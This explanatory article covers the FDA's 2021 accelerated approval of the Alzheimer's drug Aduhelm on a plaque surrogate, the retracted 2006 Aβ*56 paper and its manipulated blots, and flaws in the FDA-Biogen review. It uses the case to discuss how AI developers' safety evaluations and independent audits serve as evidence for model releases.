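# The Aduhelm approval, altered drug-trial data and the auditing of AI developers' safety evidence

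## What is a surrogate endpoint, and why compare a drug approval with an AI release?

Aduhelm (aducanumab) is an Alzheimer's drug from Biogen, a biotechnology company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a drug may be sold in the United States, approved it on 7 June 2021. The FDA based the approval on brain scans showing that the drug cleared deposits of a protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Whether it also slowed their mental decline was still in dispute. Companies that build advanced AI models release them on similar evidence, using test results to stand in for an outcome nobody has yet observed. But the company that ran the tests usually also decides whether to release the model.

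### Surrogate endpoints

A clinical trial tests a drug on people, and its endpoints are the things researchers measure to judge whether the drug worked. The most direct endpoints are clinical outcomes, meaning whether patients feel better, function better or live longer. Because those can take years to show, researchers may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, such as a scan result or a laboratory value, that they expect to predict the clinical outcome.

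Blood pressure is a familiar example of a surrogate endpoint. People take blood-pressure pills to avoid a stroke, but a trial that counts strokes has to follow a lot of people for a long time. According to FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development*, many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the upper of the two numbers) lowers the risk of stroke. A company with a new pill can therefore run a smaller, faster trial that measures only blood pressure.

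Earlier trials in which researchers measured both the surrogate and the outcome it stands in for justify the shortcut. Without them, a lower reading wouldn't be evidence that patients benefit. The FDA grades surrogates by how much is known about them. A "candidate" surrogate is still under study. A "reasonably likely" one has a strong rationale in biology or population data but too few clinical results to support it. A "validated" one, like blood pressure, has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data, and the agency accepts it as evidence of benefit. Between 2010 and 2012, the agency approved 45 percent of new drugs on the basis of a surrogate.

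A surrogate's validation is also limited to particular uses. FDA warns in its *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* that a surrogate suitable for one drug programme may not suit another in a different clinical setting. For example, a company may use bone density to win approval of an osteoporosis drug for men, but only after trials in postmenopausal women have shown that the drug prevents spinal fractures. The agency also removes from the table any surrogate that supported an early approval if later trials fail to find the expected benefit.

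### Accelerated approval and Aduhelm

Ordinary approval requires evidence of an effect on a clinical outcome or a validated surrogate. Accelerated approval is an FDA route that lets a drug for a serious disease go on sale on weaker evidence, with the benefit to be confirmed later. The U.S. Code's *Expedited approval of drugs for serious or life-threatening diseases or conditions* requires the drug to have an effect on a surrogate that is "reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit". This phrase predates 2021 and appears in the U.S. Code (2013). The agency may require the sponsor (the company that runs a drug's trials and applies for its approval) to run another study after approval. If that study fails to verify the benefit, or the sponsor does not pursue it with due diligence, the agency may withdraw the drug through a faster procedure than usual.

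The argument for such a drug rests on two claims, that the drug changes the surrogate and that changing the surrogate helps the patient. Accelerated approval relaxes the standard of evidence only for the second. Under the U.S. Code, the drug itself still needs the normal "substantial evidence", but the agency can rely on evidence from outside well-controlled trials, such as disease biology or population studies, to decide whether a surrogate is reasonably likely to predict benefit. So a drug can have excellent evidence that it changes the surrogate and little more than a good hypothesis that this change helps patients.

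Aduhelm's surrogate endpoint was amyloid plaque, which consists of clumps of a protein fragment called amyloid beta that form between the nerve cells of people with Alzheimer's. Doctors can estimate the amount of plaque in a living brain with positron emission tomography (PET). They inject a faintly radioactive tracer that binds to plaque, and a scanner records where it collects. According to the FDA (2021), researchers in the Aduhelm trials compared the signal from brain regions that Alzheimer's usually affects with the signal from a region it usually spares. A bigger difference means more plaque. The scan does not measure memory or the ability to live alone.

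On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted Aduhelm accelerated approval for Alzheimer's disease because it reduced amyloid plaque in the brain. The FDA reported that across three studies with 3,482 patients, plaque fell in patients on the drug, with larger falls at higher doses and over longer periods, and did not fall in the comparison groups. But Patrizia Cavazzoni, then director of the agency's drug centre, wrote in *FDA's Decision to Approve New Treatment for Alzheimer's Disease* that one of the two large late-stage trials had shown slower clinical decline and the other had not, and that the data left "residual uncertainties" about benefit. The agency concluded that less plaque was reasonably likely to mean slower decline, and it required Biogen to run a new randomised trial to test this.

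### How a trial arrives at its result

A result on any endpoint, surrogate or clinical, is only as reliable as the trial that produced it. The trials that an approval mainly rests on are called pivotal, and sometimes there is only one. The FDA approved Tavneos, a drug for a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, in October 2021 based on a single late-stage trial of 331 patients.

Blinding means keeping patients, doctors and analysts from knowing who received the drug. Many judgments in a trial are subjective, such as whether a patient is in remission or whether a missed visit counts, and someone who knows which answer favours the drug will tend to find reasons for it, perhaps without noticing. Database lock is the point after which nobody may change the trial data and the statisticians compute the results. Before the lock, staff enter the remaining records, check them against their sources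 and settle open queries. Nobody breaks the blind until after the lock. FDA's *Proposal to Withdraw Marketing Approval; Notice of Opportunity for a Hearing* (2026), which concerns Tavneos, explains that this order matters because a correction made before unblinding cannot be biased by knowledge of who received which treatment. The trial standard from ICH, the international council that harmonises drug rules, allows changes after unblinding only in exceptional circumstances, and the sponsor should then justify them and disclose them in the trial report.

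The result usually comes with a p-value, which is, informally, the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the drug did nothing and the other assumptions of the test held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. In *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016), the American Statistical Association cautions that the p-value is not the probability that the drug is useless, and that nobody should base a decision only on whether it passes a threshold. Regulators and companies still care a great deal about whether a trial's p-value falls below 0.05.

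Reclassifying a single patient can turn a failed trial into a successful one, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 patients take a new drug and 100 take the standard treatment, and 59 recover in the drug group against 46 in the other. The usual test for comparing two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.066, which misses the conventional threshold of 0.05. If one more patient in the drug group is reclassified as recovered, making it 60 against 46, the p-value falls to about 0.047 and the trial succeeds. But the second p-value means very little if the person choosing which patient to re-examine can see the groups and the first result.

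A false positive is a result that shows an effect where there is none. With a significance threshold of 0.05, about one in twenty trials of a useless drug will produce a false positive by chance. The risk rises quickly with the number of analyses. If analysts run fourteen independent analyses, the chance that at least one is significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁴, or about 51 percent. This is why Wasserstein and Lazar insist that readers must know how many analyses the researchers ran and how they chose which to report.

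### How AI developers release models

AI developers, the companies that train and release advanced AI models, also gather evidence before a launch. Their staff run safety evaluations, which test whether a model can do, or tends to do, something harmful, such as breaking into a computer network. The developers report the results in a system card, which they publish when they release the model.

The system card for Claude Fable 5, which the American developer Anthropic released in June 2026, ran to 319 pages, Fortune (2026) reported. Anthropic had at first judged models of this class too dangerous to release because of their skill at finding flaws in software, but then concluded that new safeguards made a general release safe enough. In the card, Anthropic described its pre-deployment evaluations and explained that only a small number of trusted partners would get a version without some of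 those safeguards. It repeated this arrangement for the next version, according to its *System Card* (2026) of 1 September.

Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra, the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability under its own rules, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI itself set the threshold, judged that the model had met it, and decided that stronger protections made the release acceptable. It had said beforehand that the public would get details of its testing in the system card, published at launch.

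An AI release resembles a drug approval in two ways. The party that profits from release produces the evidence, and that evidence measures a stand-in for what people care about. Biogen, which ran the Aduhelm trials, estimated that the drug might bring in $18 billion a year at its peak, according to the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce's *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022). Anthropic had confidentially filed for a stock-market listing just over a week before it released Fable 5, Fortune noted. Each company therefore had reason to hope for favourable results, though neither fact shows that anyone cheated. Plaque on a scan stands in for a patient's decline, and a model's behaviour in a test stands in for what it will do, or help people do, once the public has it.

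The comparison is inexact. Aduhelm's surrogate was supposed to predict a benefit, whereas a safety evaluation is mostly supposed to predict the absence of a harm. That is harder to establish, because testers who find nothing may not have looked in the right place. A drug also stays the same molecule after approval, while developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Finally, Biogen needed the FDA's approval to sell Aduhelm, but AI developers generally decide for themselves whether to release a model.

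That last difference is where auditing comes in. An audit, for AI, is a check by a person or body outside the developer, who compares its claims with non-public records and with tests of the auditor's own. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, similarly define it as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep and secure access to non-public information. (Drug-trial usage is confusingly different. In the glossary of ICH, an audit is an examination that the sponsor, its contractor or a research institution carries out, and the regulator's own check is an "inspection".)

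### Three ways the evidence can fail

People who object to a drug approval or an AI release often fail to separate three complaints that call for different remedies: the numbers are false, the numbers are true but predict little, and the person or body judging them is not independent.

Numbers are false when the reported result does not match what happened in the trial or test. The accusation of fraud often made against Aduhelm is of this kind. Tavneos is the clearer example. According to FDA's *CDER proposes to withdraw approval of TAVNEOS*, unblinded staff manipulated the pivotal trial's results so that the drug looked effective. (Amgen, which now owns the drug's maker, maintains that the data are accurate and the changes were appropriate.) The trial's endpoint was remission as scored by clinicians, not a laboratory surrogate, so choosing a sound endpoint does not prevent this failure.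 Running many analyses and hiding the unfavourable ones also makes the numbers false, because the reported p-value no longer means what it appears to mean. Catching any of this requires checking the raw records behind the reported result. For a drug, these include patient records; for an AI model, they are transcripts, run logs and the grading code.

Raw records help much less when the numbers are accurate but predict little. An inspector could confirm that every Aduhelm scan was accurate and still not know whether the patients would keep their memories for longer. Similarly, an auditor could confirm that an AI model behaved well in every test its developer ran and still not know how it would behave in real use, if the tests resemble that use too little. Both need evidence on whether the measurements predict the outcome, and for a new drug or model, much of that evidence may not exist until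 after release.

Whoever decides on release lacks independence if they have a stake in the answer or work too closely with the party that does. The FDA is formally separate from the companies it regulates, but the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce criticised it for working too closely with Biogen. The problem is plainer with AI, because the developer usually decides whether to release its own system. Bringing in outsiders does not automatically solve this. Brundage and colleagues observe that developers who grant access to non-public information can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the resulting assessment. Independence does not fix the other two failures either. The FDA says it approved Tavneos more than three years before learning that the company had withheld the original analysis.

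## Was the evidence behind Aduhelm's approval manipulated?

No one has shown that it was. The manipulated images come from a 2006 paper on mice and rats, while the FDA approved Aduhelm based on brain scans from Biogen's trials in patients. People confuse the paper with the trial evidence because both involve amyloid beta. But the paper was about a form of the protein that stays dissolved in the fluid around brain cells, and the scans measured plaque, which is solid. Researchers in the field disagree about whether the paper pushed Alzheimer's research in a direction that helped drugs like Aduhelm.

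### What the 2006 paper claimed

By the early 2000s, many researchers suspected that plaque was not the most harmful form of amyloid beta. The amount of plaque in a person's brain correlates poorly with their mental decline, so researchers had turned to oligomers, small clusters of the protein that dissolve in bodily fluids. Pathologists had found more of these in people with Alzheimer's than in people whose minds were sound. But nobody had proved that any one oligomer causes mental decline, according to *Blots on a field?* (Piller, 2022), an investigation published in Science.

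*A specific amyloid-beta protein assembly in the brain impairs memory*, published in Nature in 2006 by Sylvain Lesné, Karen Ashe and six co-authors, seemed to supply the proof. Lesné was a junior researcher in Ashe's laboratory at the University of Minnesota. The team studied Tg2576 mice, which carry a human gene variant linked to Alzheimer's. These mice remember normally when young. Their memory gets worse between about 6 and 14 months, although they aren't losing brain cells, and they form abundant plaque only after that. So plaque couldn't easily explain the middle-aged mice's memory loss.

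The team proposed that a soluble cluster of about twelve copies of the protein fragment, with a mass of 56 kilodaltons, damages memory independently of plaque. They named it Aβ∗56 (pronounced "amyloid beta star 56"). They reported that after they purified it from the brains of impaired mice and injected it into young rats, the rats became much worse at recalling things they had already learned, such as the location of a hidden platform in a maze. If they were right, there was reason to doubt that clearing plaque would help patients, so the paper would be an odd basis for a plaque-clearing drug.

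### The duplicated bands

Much of the evidence consisted of Western blots, a standard way to see which proteins a tissue sample contains. A technician puts samples in side-by-side lanes on a gel and uses electricity to drive the proteins through it. The gel works like a sieve, so lighter proteins travel farther. Antibodies with a fluorescent tag then stick to the protein of interest, which shows up as a band. The band's position indicates the protein's weight, and its intensity roughly indicates the amount. In the blot that drew the most attention, the samples came from mice between 12 and 20 months old, and the level of Aβ∗56 appeared to rise with age.

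Two lanes hold material from different animals, so their bands should differ slightly even when the amounts are similar. If somebody has copied a band from one place to another, the reader can't know what the gel showed in the second place.

Matthew Schrag, a neuroscientist and physician at Vanderbilt University, came across Lesné's work in December 2021 on PubPeer, a website where scientists flag possible errors in papers. Other users had pointed out bands that looked duplicated in several articles. Schrag confirmed the problems, then searched papers that nobody had flagged, including the one in Nature, where he thought he could see cut marks around some of the bands. Ashe responded by posting an unpublished version of the blot, and Schrag ran his overlay test on it.

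He began with two sets of bands that looked abnormally alike. They were supposed to show proteins that emerge later in a mouse's life, not Aβ∗56. He matched their contrast, turned the backgrounds black, coloured one set red and the other green, and aligned their size and orientation. Then he laid one set over the other. Identical areas appeared yellow, while areas that differed stayed red or green.

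Finally he calculated a correlation coefficient. Take a small group of pixels, and call its brightness x in one image and y at the same spot in the other. The standard coefficient, taken over all such groups, is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where x̄ and ȳ are the average brightnesses. Identical images give r = 1, and on a plot of y against x every point falls on a straight line. Schrag's two sets gave 0.98, which Piller calls highly unlikely to occur by chance. Naturally produced bands also correlate somewhat, but far less.

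The 0.98 correlation is less decisive than it looks, because any two smudges will correlate to some extent once somebody has aligned them and matched their contrast. Schrag also picked this pair because the bands already looked alike, and searching many bands is more likely to turn up an unusually good match than choosing a pair at random. Ashe argued on PubPeer that bands which travel close together in a gel can have similar shapes. A sceptical blog post, *The amyloid Western blot* (2022), objected that nobody had validated Schrag's method of aligning bands and that Piller had not answered Ashe's point.

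These objections to the number are fair, but the case did not depend on it alone. Science asked two independent image analysts, Elisabeth Bik and Jana Christopher, to review Schrag's findings. Bik found his conclusions compelling, and Christopher agreed about the many duplicated images and found dubious blots that he had missed. Dennis Selkoe of Harvard, a leading advocate of the oligomer hypothesis, had cited the Nature paper at least 13 times. He still concluded that manipulation was the only explanation for at least 12 or 15 images across Lesné's papers.

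### Why published images could not prove misconduct

Schrag described his findings as red flags, not proof of misconduct, because proof would require the original, complete images and in some cases the raw numerical data. Bik and Christopher pointed out that ordinary image processing can leave marks that look like tampering, and Schrag accepted this.

The unpublished blot that Ashe posted, a less processed record, weakened one suspicion and strengthened another. It had no cut marks, so the marks that Schrag had first noticed were probably harmless artefacts. But he and Selkoe also saw bands in it that someone had copied from adjacent areas, which they considered far more incriminating. Schrag never got the full-resolution originals. Lesné and Ashe did not respond when Science asked for them, and the agreements under which scientists share data don't give access to outside investigators of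 misconduct.

Even the originals might not show who altered an image, or why. Megan Larson, who had worked for Lesné, told Piller that Lesné prepared all the images for the papers she wrote with him. Schrag found no anomalies when he spot-checked papers that Ashe had published without Lesné. This evidence is circumstantial, and Lesné did not respond to requests for comment.

### From the Science report to the retraction

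In January 2022, Schrag took his concerns to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. In July, Nature attached a warning to the paper days after an inquiry from Science, and Science published Piller's article the following week. Nature retracted *A specific amyloid-β protein assembly in the brain impairs memory* on 24 June 2024. The *Retraction Note* (Lesné, Koh and colleagues, 2024) refers to signs of "excessive manipulation" in the figures, including splicing, duplication and use of an eraser tool, and adds that nobody can verify the data from the records. Six of the eight authors, including Ashe, agreed to the retraction. Lesné disagreed, and one did not reply.

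The University of Minnesota had cleared Lesné of misconduct over the 2006 Nature paper in 2023 (Ingraham, 2025, *Alzheimer’s researcher alleged to have doctored images is leaving UMN*). It is agreed that the images show manipulation, but no named person has been found to have committed misconduct over that paper. Lesné resigned from the university effective 1 March 2025. By then the university had alerted journals to "data integrity concerns" about four more papers, according to The Minnesota Star Tribune's *University of Minnesota Alzheimer’s researcher accused of manipulating images resigns* (2025). In 2026 another journal retracted a 2011 paper by Lesné, Ashe and others because of concern that one of its figures duplicated a figure from the Nature paper (Reed, Hofmeister and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction notice to “Cognitive effects of cell-derived and synthetically-derived Aβ oligomers”*).

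Ashe still defends the underlying science. She told the Star Tribune that she had agreed to retract partly because newer research had reproduced her team's findings. But Selkoe reported in two 2008 papers that he could not find Aβ∗56 in human tissue or fluid, and many researchers told the news site Alzforum that they had also failed to find it, though most had not published their attempts. Alzforum's *Sylvain Lesné, Who Found Aβ∗56, Accused of Image Manipulation* notes that Ashe's own group later suggested that its detection of Aβ∗56 in human spinal fluid could have been an artefact.

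### Does the approval depend on the paper?

The paper could have tainted Aduhelm's approval only if the approval depended on it. One possible link is the theory behind the drug, the amyloid hypothesis, which holds that a build-up of amyloid beta sets off the damage that causes dementia. But the hypothesis rests on much older work. Alois Alzheimer linked plaques to the disease in 1906, and in 1984 researchers identified amyloid beta as the plaques' main component. In 1991 researchers traced some inherited cases to mutations in the gene for the larger protein from which the body makes amyloid beta. This genetic evidence is especially important because it suggests a cause and not just an association. It doesn't depend on the blots made in Minnesota, though it also doesn't show that removing plaque helps someone who is already ill.

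In its summary memorandum on the approval, the FDA (2021) describes aducanumab as an antibody that binds to clumped amyloid beta, both soluble and insoluble, and lists oligomers among the forms it bound in laboratory studies. The drug therefore has some connection to oligomers. But an antibody can bind to oligomers whether or not Aβ∗56 exists, and the FDA approved Aduhelm for its effect on plaque, not on oligomers.

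Both bodies of work also used Tg2576 mice, a strain that Ashe created in the mid-1990s and that became a popular model of the disease. Studies in the Aduhelm application showed that the antibody, or a mouse version of it, reduced plaque in aged Tg2576 mice. The dispute is over some of what Lesné and his co-authors reported finding in these mice, not over the strain itself.

That leaves the evidence the FDA weighed. The plaque results came from patients' scans, so the paper could have entered only through the assumption that less plaque means slower decline. The FDA gave six reasons for that assumption:

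- Plaque is a defining feature of Alzheimer's, and mutations affecting amyloid cause an inherited form of it.
- Across Biogen's three trials, groups that lost more plaque generally declined less.
- One large trial and one small early trial had favourable clinical results.
- Among other antibodies against amyloid beta, those that removed more plaque were associated with slower decline.
- Aducanumab also reduced markers of tau, a second protein that accumulates in the disease, and of damage to nerve cells.
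- In a follow-up study, patients whose plaque had fallen furthest tended to be more stable.

Whether or not these reasons were good enough, they did not include the 2006 paper or Aβ∗56. Billy Dunn, who directed the FDA's neuroscience office, mentioned neither when he explained the decision to the agency's outside advisers in *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer’s disease* (2021).

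### Did the paper misdirect the field?

The paper could still have mattered indirectly, by sustaining funding for amyloid research and belief in the amyloid hypothesis when both might otherwise have declined. Thomas Südhof, a Nobel laureate at Stanford, told Piller that it gave the amyloid and oligomer hypotheses an "important boost" as doubts were rising. He said the obvious damage was wasted NIH funding and wasted thinking, because other scientists used the results as a starting point for their own experiments. By 2022, about 2,300 scholarly articles had cited the paper. Annual NIH support for studies labelled "amyloid, oligomer, and Alzheimer's" rose from near zero to $287 million in 2021. Schrag worried that even if misconduct is rare, a false idea in a key position can distort a whole body of knowledge.

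Many specialists think this gives the paper far too much credit. Mathias Jucker of the University of Tübingen told Alzforum that it was one of many papers on toxic oligomers, and that he doubted the field would have developed differently without it. Selkoe, who had found the evidence of manipulation convincing, wrote to Science with Jeffrey Cummings of the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, to object to Piller's account. They argued in *Letter from Leading Alz Researchers* that the paper had "minimal, if any, impact" on the amyloid hypothesis. They said that researchers had established by 2008 that they could not replicate the findings, that no drug in development specifically targeted Aβ∗56, and that no patient had entered a trial because of it.

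Ashe objected on different grounds. She told Alzforum that there are two general types of amyloid beta, that Aβ∗56 belongs to one and plaque to the other, and that drug developers had targeted the plaque type. She wrote that she had been warning for more than 20 years that drugs against plaque were likely to fail. In her view, companies had pursued amyloid because of human genetics and mouse studies from many laboratories.

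Several of these people have a stake in the answer. Ashe was defending her own work. Selkoe is a director of Prothena, which develops drugs in this area, and Cummings has consulted for many companies, including Biogen. If the government found fraud and recovered grant money, Schrag might be eligible for a share.

Nobody can say how much of the growth in funding was due to this one paper, since other groups were publishing on oligomers too. But most of the laboratories that failed to find Aβ∗56 never published the failure, and researchers went on citing the paper, so Selkoe and Cummings are too generous when they write that the field policed itself. Researchers probably wasted a good deal of effort on one oligomer because of the paper, and perhaps on oligomers in general, but companies would probably have pursued amyloid drugs anyway. None of the critics in Piller's article traces a decision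 by Biogen or the FDA to the paper.

### How the stories merged

Schrag is one link between them. He had already publicly criticised the Aduhelm approval when, in August 2021, a colleague put him in touch with an attorney investigating simufilam, another experimental Alzheimer's drug, from Cassava Sciences. The attorney's clients were two neuroscientists who were also short sellers, so they would profit if Cassava's share price fell. Schrag accepted $18,000 to examine published images related to the drug, and he sent the NIH reports on 34 papers by scientists with links to Cassava. He found Lesné's papers while looking for similar examples on PubPeer.

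The confusion may come partly from the Cassava affair, which did involve allegations of doctored research behind a drug. That drug was simufilam, which came from a different company than Aduhelm and which the FDA had not approved. A petition on the short sellers' behalf asked the FDA to pause two late-stage trials. The agency refused in February 2022, saying a petition was the wrong way to intervene. By July 2022 journals had retracted seven of the papers Schrag questioned, and Cassava denied any misconduct.

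Piller's article introduced Schrag as a critic of Aduhelm, devoted a sidebar to Cassava, and presented the suspect images as a threat to the reigning theory of Alzheimer's. Piller did not write that the FDA had approved Aduhelm on fraudulent data, but a hurried reader could conclude that it had. Ashe complained that Piller had mixed up the two forms of amyloid beta, and the long failure of Alzheimer's drugs with an accusation about particular images. Articles still tend to cover these subjects together. Ars Technica's *What’s the deal with Alzheimer’s disease and amyloid?* (2026), for example, opens with retracted amyloid papers, fraud indictments of some scientists and the drugs that target the protein.

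### Has anyone found false data in Biogen's application?

The FDA looked for altered data before it approved Aduhelm. Its inspectors visited Biogen and two clinical sites and, according to the FDA memorandum, paid special attention to any changes made after unblinding. They concluded that the studies appeared adequate and that the sites' data were acceptable. This is some reassurance, but two sites are a small sample for trials with thousands of patients.

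The results are also weak evidence against falsification. Biogen submitted one large trial in which patients on the high dose did slightly worse than those on placebo (p = 0.83), and this became the main argument against approval. A company willing to alter its clinical data would presumably have altered that result first. The case against falsification is weaker for the plaque scans, which favoured the drug in every trial.

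As of December 2026, no regulator, court or journal appears to have found that Biogen falsified the scans or the clinical data. The House Oversight and Energy and Commerce Committees' investigation recorded concerns from the FDA's own statisticians that the clinical results were inconsistent. The statisticians doubted that the results showed the drug worked, but they did not accuse Biogen of inventing data.

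## What went wrong in the Aduhelm review?

The Aduhelm review went wrong in how the FDA handled the disagreement between Biogen's two largest trials. The agency had the trial data and its own statisticians saw the disagreement, so hidden evidence does not explain the approval. The FDA's neuroscience office spent a year working with Biogen on the case for the drug, and stopped inviting the statisticians after they raised concerns. After the clinical results failed to persuade outside advisers and then an internal council, the FDA approved the drug for its effect on plaque. It had not asked either group to consider that effect as a basis for approval. Whether plaque was a reasonable surrogate is a separate question. The evidence for it has improved since 2021, though it still points to a small benefit.

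### Two identical trials with different results

In 2015, Biogen began its two large trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, which had the same design. About 1,650 people with early Alzheimer's joined each trial and received an infusion of a low dose, a high dose or a placebo every four weeks. The main endpoint was the change after 78 weeks in their score on the Clinical Dementia Rating–Sum of Boxes (CDR-SB). *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease* explains that a clinician interviews the patient and someone who knows the patient, then rates each of six areas, such as memory, judgment and personal care, from 0 (no impairment) to 3 (severe). The total runs from 0 to 18, and a higher score is worse.

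On 21 March 2019 Biogen stopped both trials after an independent committee found that neither was likely to meet its endpoint. The committee had carried out a futility analysis, which uses the results so far to estimate whether a trial still has a realistic chance of success. The analysis pooled the data from both trials, according to *Anti-Amyloid Therapies for Alzheimer’s Disease and the Amyloid Cascade Hypothesis*. Pooling is sensible if two identical trials are heading for the same result, but if their results differ, a trial that is going badly can mask one that is going well. About six months later Biogen announced that the prediction had been wrong and the high dose had succeeded in EMERGE.

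In EMERGE, patients on placebo got worse by 1.74 points and patients on the high dose by 1.35, a difference of 0.39 points, or 22 percent less decline (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose did 0.03 points worse than those on placebo. The low dose made no significant difference in either trial, according to *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease*. Because Biogen had stopped the trials early, only a little over half of the patients had finished.

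One way to interpret two conflicting trials is to average their results. The 95 percent confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) was −0.69 to −0.09 in EMERGE and −0.26 to 0.33 in ENGAGE. Negative numbers favour the drug. Weighting each trial by its precision gives an average of about −0.18 points, with an interval from about −0.39 to 0.03, which suggests a benefit but is also compatible with none.

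The other way is to look for a reason one trial failed, and the obvious candidate was the dose. Biogen at first gave smaller doses to carriers of APOE ε4, a gene variant that makes brain swelling on these drugs more likely, and later raised them. Patients in ENGAGE who received at least 14 infusions of the high dose did about as well as the high-dose patients in EMERGE. But nobody had randomised patients to receive 14 high doses, so those who received them may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected how quickly they declined.

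The plaque results make the dose explanation harder to accept. Researchers measure plaque in centiloids, a scale on which 0 is typical of healthy young people and 100 of people with Alzheimer's. Compared with placebo, the high dose lowered plaque by 64.2 centiloids in EMERGE and 53.5 in ENGAGE, according to *Amyloid-beta-targeting monoclonal antibodies in early Alzheimer’s disease* (Santos and da Silva, 2026). So the high dose reduced plaque 83 percent as much in ENGAGE as in EMERGE, but with none of the clinical benefit. If clearing plaque slows decline in proportion, the high-dose patients in ENGAGE should have been about 0.32 points ahead of the placebo group, which is just outside the trial's confidence interval.

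The trials' results may have differed because patients benefit only once nearly all their plaque has gone. On the high dose, 48 percent of patients in EMERGE fell below the threshold for a positive scan, against 31 percent in ENGAGE. If benefit depended on crossing that threshold, the expected difference in ENGAGE would be about 0.25 points, which is only just consistent with the data. The hypothesis isn't absurd, but it came after the results and needed a new trial to test it.

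### A year of joint work

In May 2019, two months after the trials stopped, Alfred Sandrock, then Biogen's head of research, met Billy Dunn of the FDA's neuroscience office at a conference in Philadelphia and described some of the findings. Dunn suggested a formal meeting. At that meeting, on 14 June, Biogen and the FDA agreed to analyse the data together in a working group. In its minutes, the FDA described an "incomplete, complicated, and partially discordant data set".

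The House Committees on Oversight and Reform and on Energy and Commerce found that FDA staff and Biogen had at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between July 2019 and July 2020. The true number is unknown, and at least 66 of the calls and email exchanges had no official record beyond the scheduling emails. An FDA reviewer told the Committees that Biogen kept the records of the working group's meetings and emailed them to the agency, although FDA guidance makes the agency responsible for the minutes of formal meetings.

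The FDA had reasons for working closely with Biogen. It often advises companies while they develop a drug, and millions of people had a fatal disease that no existing drug could slow. The data were also messy, and Biogen knew them best. After complaints from Public Citizen, a consumer group, the agency reviewed its own conduct in the spring of 2021. It found that the collaboration "exceeded the norm in some respects" but was consistent with FDA policy, partly because Dunn had thought that EMERGE might be "a home run".

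The Committees rejected that justification because the order of events didn't support it. The FDA agreed to the collaboration in June 2019, when its officials still said they needed more analysis to know whether the results supported approval. They didn't have their main answers until the end of September. More fundamentally, someone who has spent months helping to build an argument is badly placed to judge it afterwards, even if they are honest and every meeting has minutes.

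The FDA's statisticians could have provided some independent judgment. In September 2019 the agency's statistical reviewer told colleagues at an internal meeting that the evidence did not meet the legal standard for effectiveness. The statisticians had taken part in the working group until then. From about October, after they raised their concerns, they were no longer invited, and nobody consulted them on the final details of the statistical models.

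### What the outside advisers read

Biogen completed its application in July 2020, and on 6 November the FDA put the drug before its advisory committee for nervous-system drugs, a panel of outside experts. The FDA usually follows such a committee's advice, though it doesn't have to. Biogen and the FDA wrote a single briefing document for the committee. Normally each writes its own, so that the experts can compare the company's case with the regulator's assessment.

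The FDA had used a joint document only nine times before, always for cancer drugs, and its cancer office had first made sure that the agency's own reviewers agreed. The neuroscience office skipped that step. The statisticians learned of this joint document when a draft arrived two or three days before their comments were due, at least a month after others had begun writing it. In October Dunn decided that there was no time to settle the dispute without postponing the meeting.

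Biogen also saw drafts of the FDA's responses while it was still writing the sections those responses addressed. On 9 October FDA staff asked the company to move a paragraph the agency had written for its own section into Biogen's, so in the final version the advisers read the FDA's words as Biogen's. The neuroscience staff pointed out that they had made several changes at the statisticians' request. But the internal review found that the document still did not give the two views equal weight and seemed to favour approval. On 30 May 2021, eight days before the FDA approved Aduhelm, the review concluded that a joint document "was not an appropriate approach in this instance".

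The joint document did not persuade any of the 11 advisers on the committee to recommend approval. They did not think it reasonable to treat the one successful trial as the main evidence and discount the other. The safeguard worked as intended here, because outsiders looked at the conflicting trials and drew much the same conclusion as the FDA's statisticians.

### The switch to plaque

At the November meeting, Dunn told the committee that the FDA was "not using the amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy". The advisers therefore spent the day discussing whether the drug slowed decline, and had no reason to debate whether lower plaque would be enough for approval.

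The FDA considered Aduhelm for ordinary approval for nine months. On 31 March and 7 April 2021 it took the application to an internal council of experts that advises on difficult decisions, and the council responded unfavourably. According to the council's minutes, its members did not discuss accelerated approval because nobody had presented it as an option. Senior officials began to discuss it seriously only after the second meeting. On 26 April Cavazzoni, the head of the drug centre, held a briefing at which most of the senior officials present backed accelerated approval on the basis of plaque. The director of the statistics office dissented, saying that the evidence did not support accelerated approval or any other kind. Two days later the FDA told Biogen about the change.

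The FDA took three weeks to change routes, from the council meeting on 7 April to the conversation with Biogen on 28 April. It approved the drug on 7 June, almost six weeks later. The Committees mistakenly describe the approval as coming after just three weeks of review under the new route. The FDA had time to take the new question back to the council, and perhaps to the outside advisers. It did not do so, and the law did not require it to.

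In its 2018 guidance to companies developing drugs for early Alzheimer's, the FDA had said there was "no sufficiently reliable evidence" that a drug's effect on markers such as amyloid would be reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit. "Reasonably likely to predict clinical benefit" is almost word for word the test that a surrogate has to pass for accelerated approval. The FDA was entitled to change its mind if the evidence had changed, but it approved the drug with that guidance still in force.

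The FDA also didn't need a surrogate to save time, because Biogen had already measured the real outcome in the same trials, with conflicting results. The plaque results were consistent across both trials, but whether a drug removes plaque is an easier question than whether it helps patients. The FDA's reasoning on the label shows how easily the first question can replace the second. The agency initially approved the drug for everyone with Alzheimer's, although Biogen had tested it only on people in the early stages. When the Committees asked why, the FDA replied that there was no reason to think the drug would bind to amyloid only in those stages. That may be true, but patients with advanced disease needed to know whether the drug would help them. A month after the approval, following public criticism, the FDA narrowed the label to early disease at Biogen's request.

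### How researchers validate a surrogate

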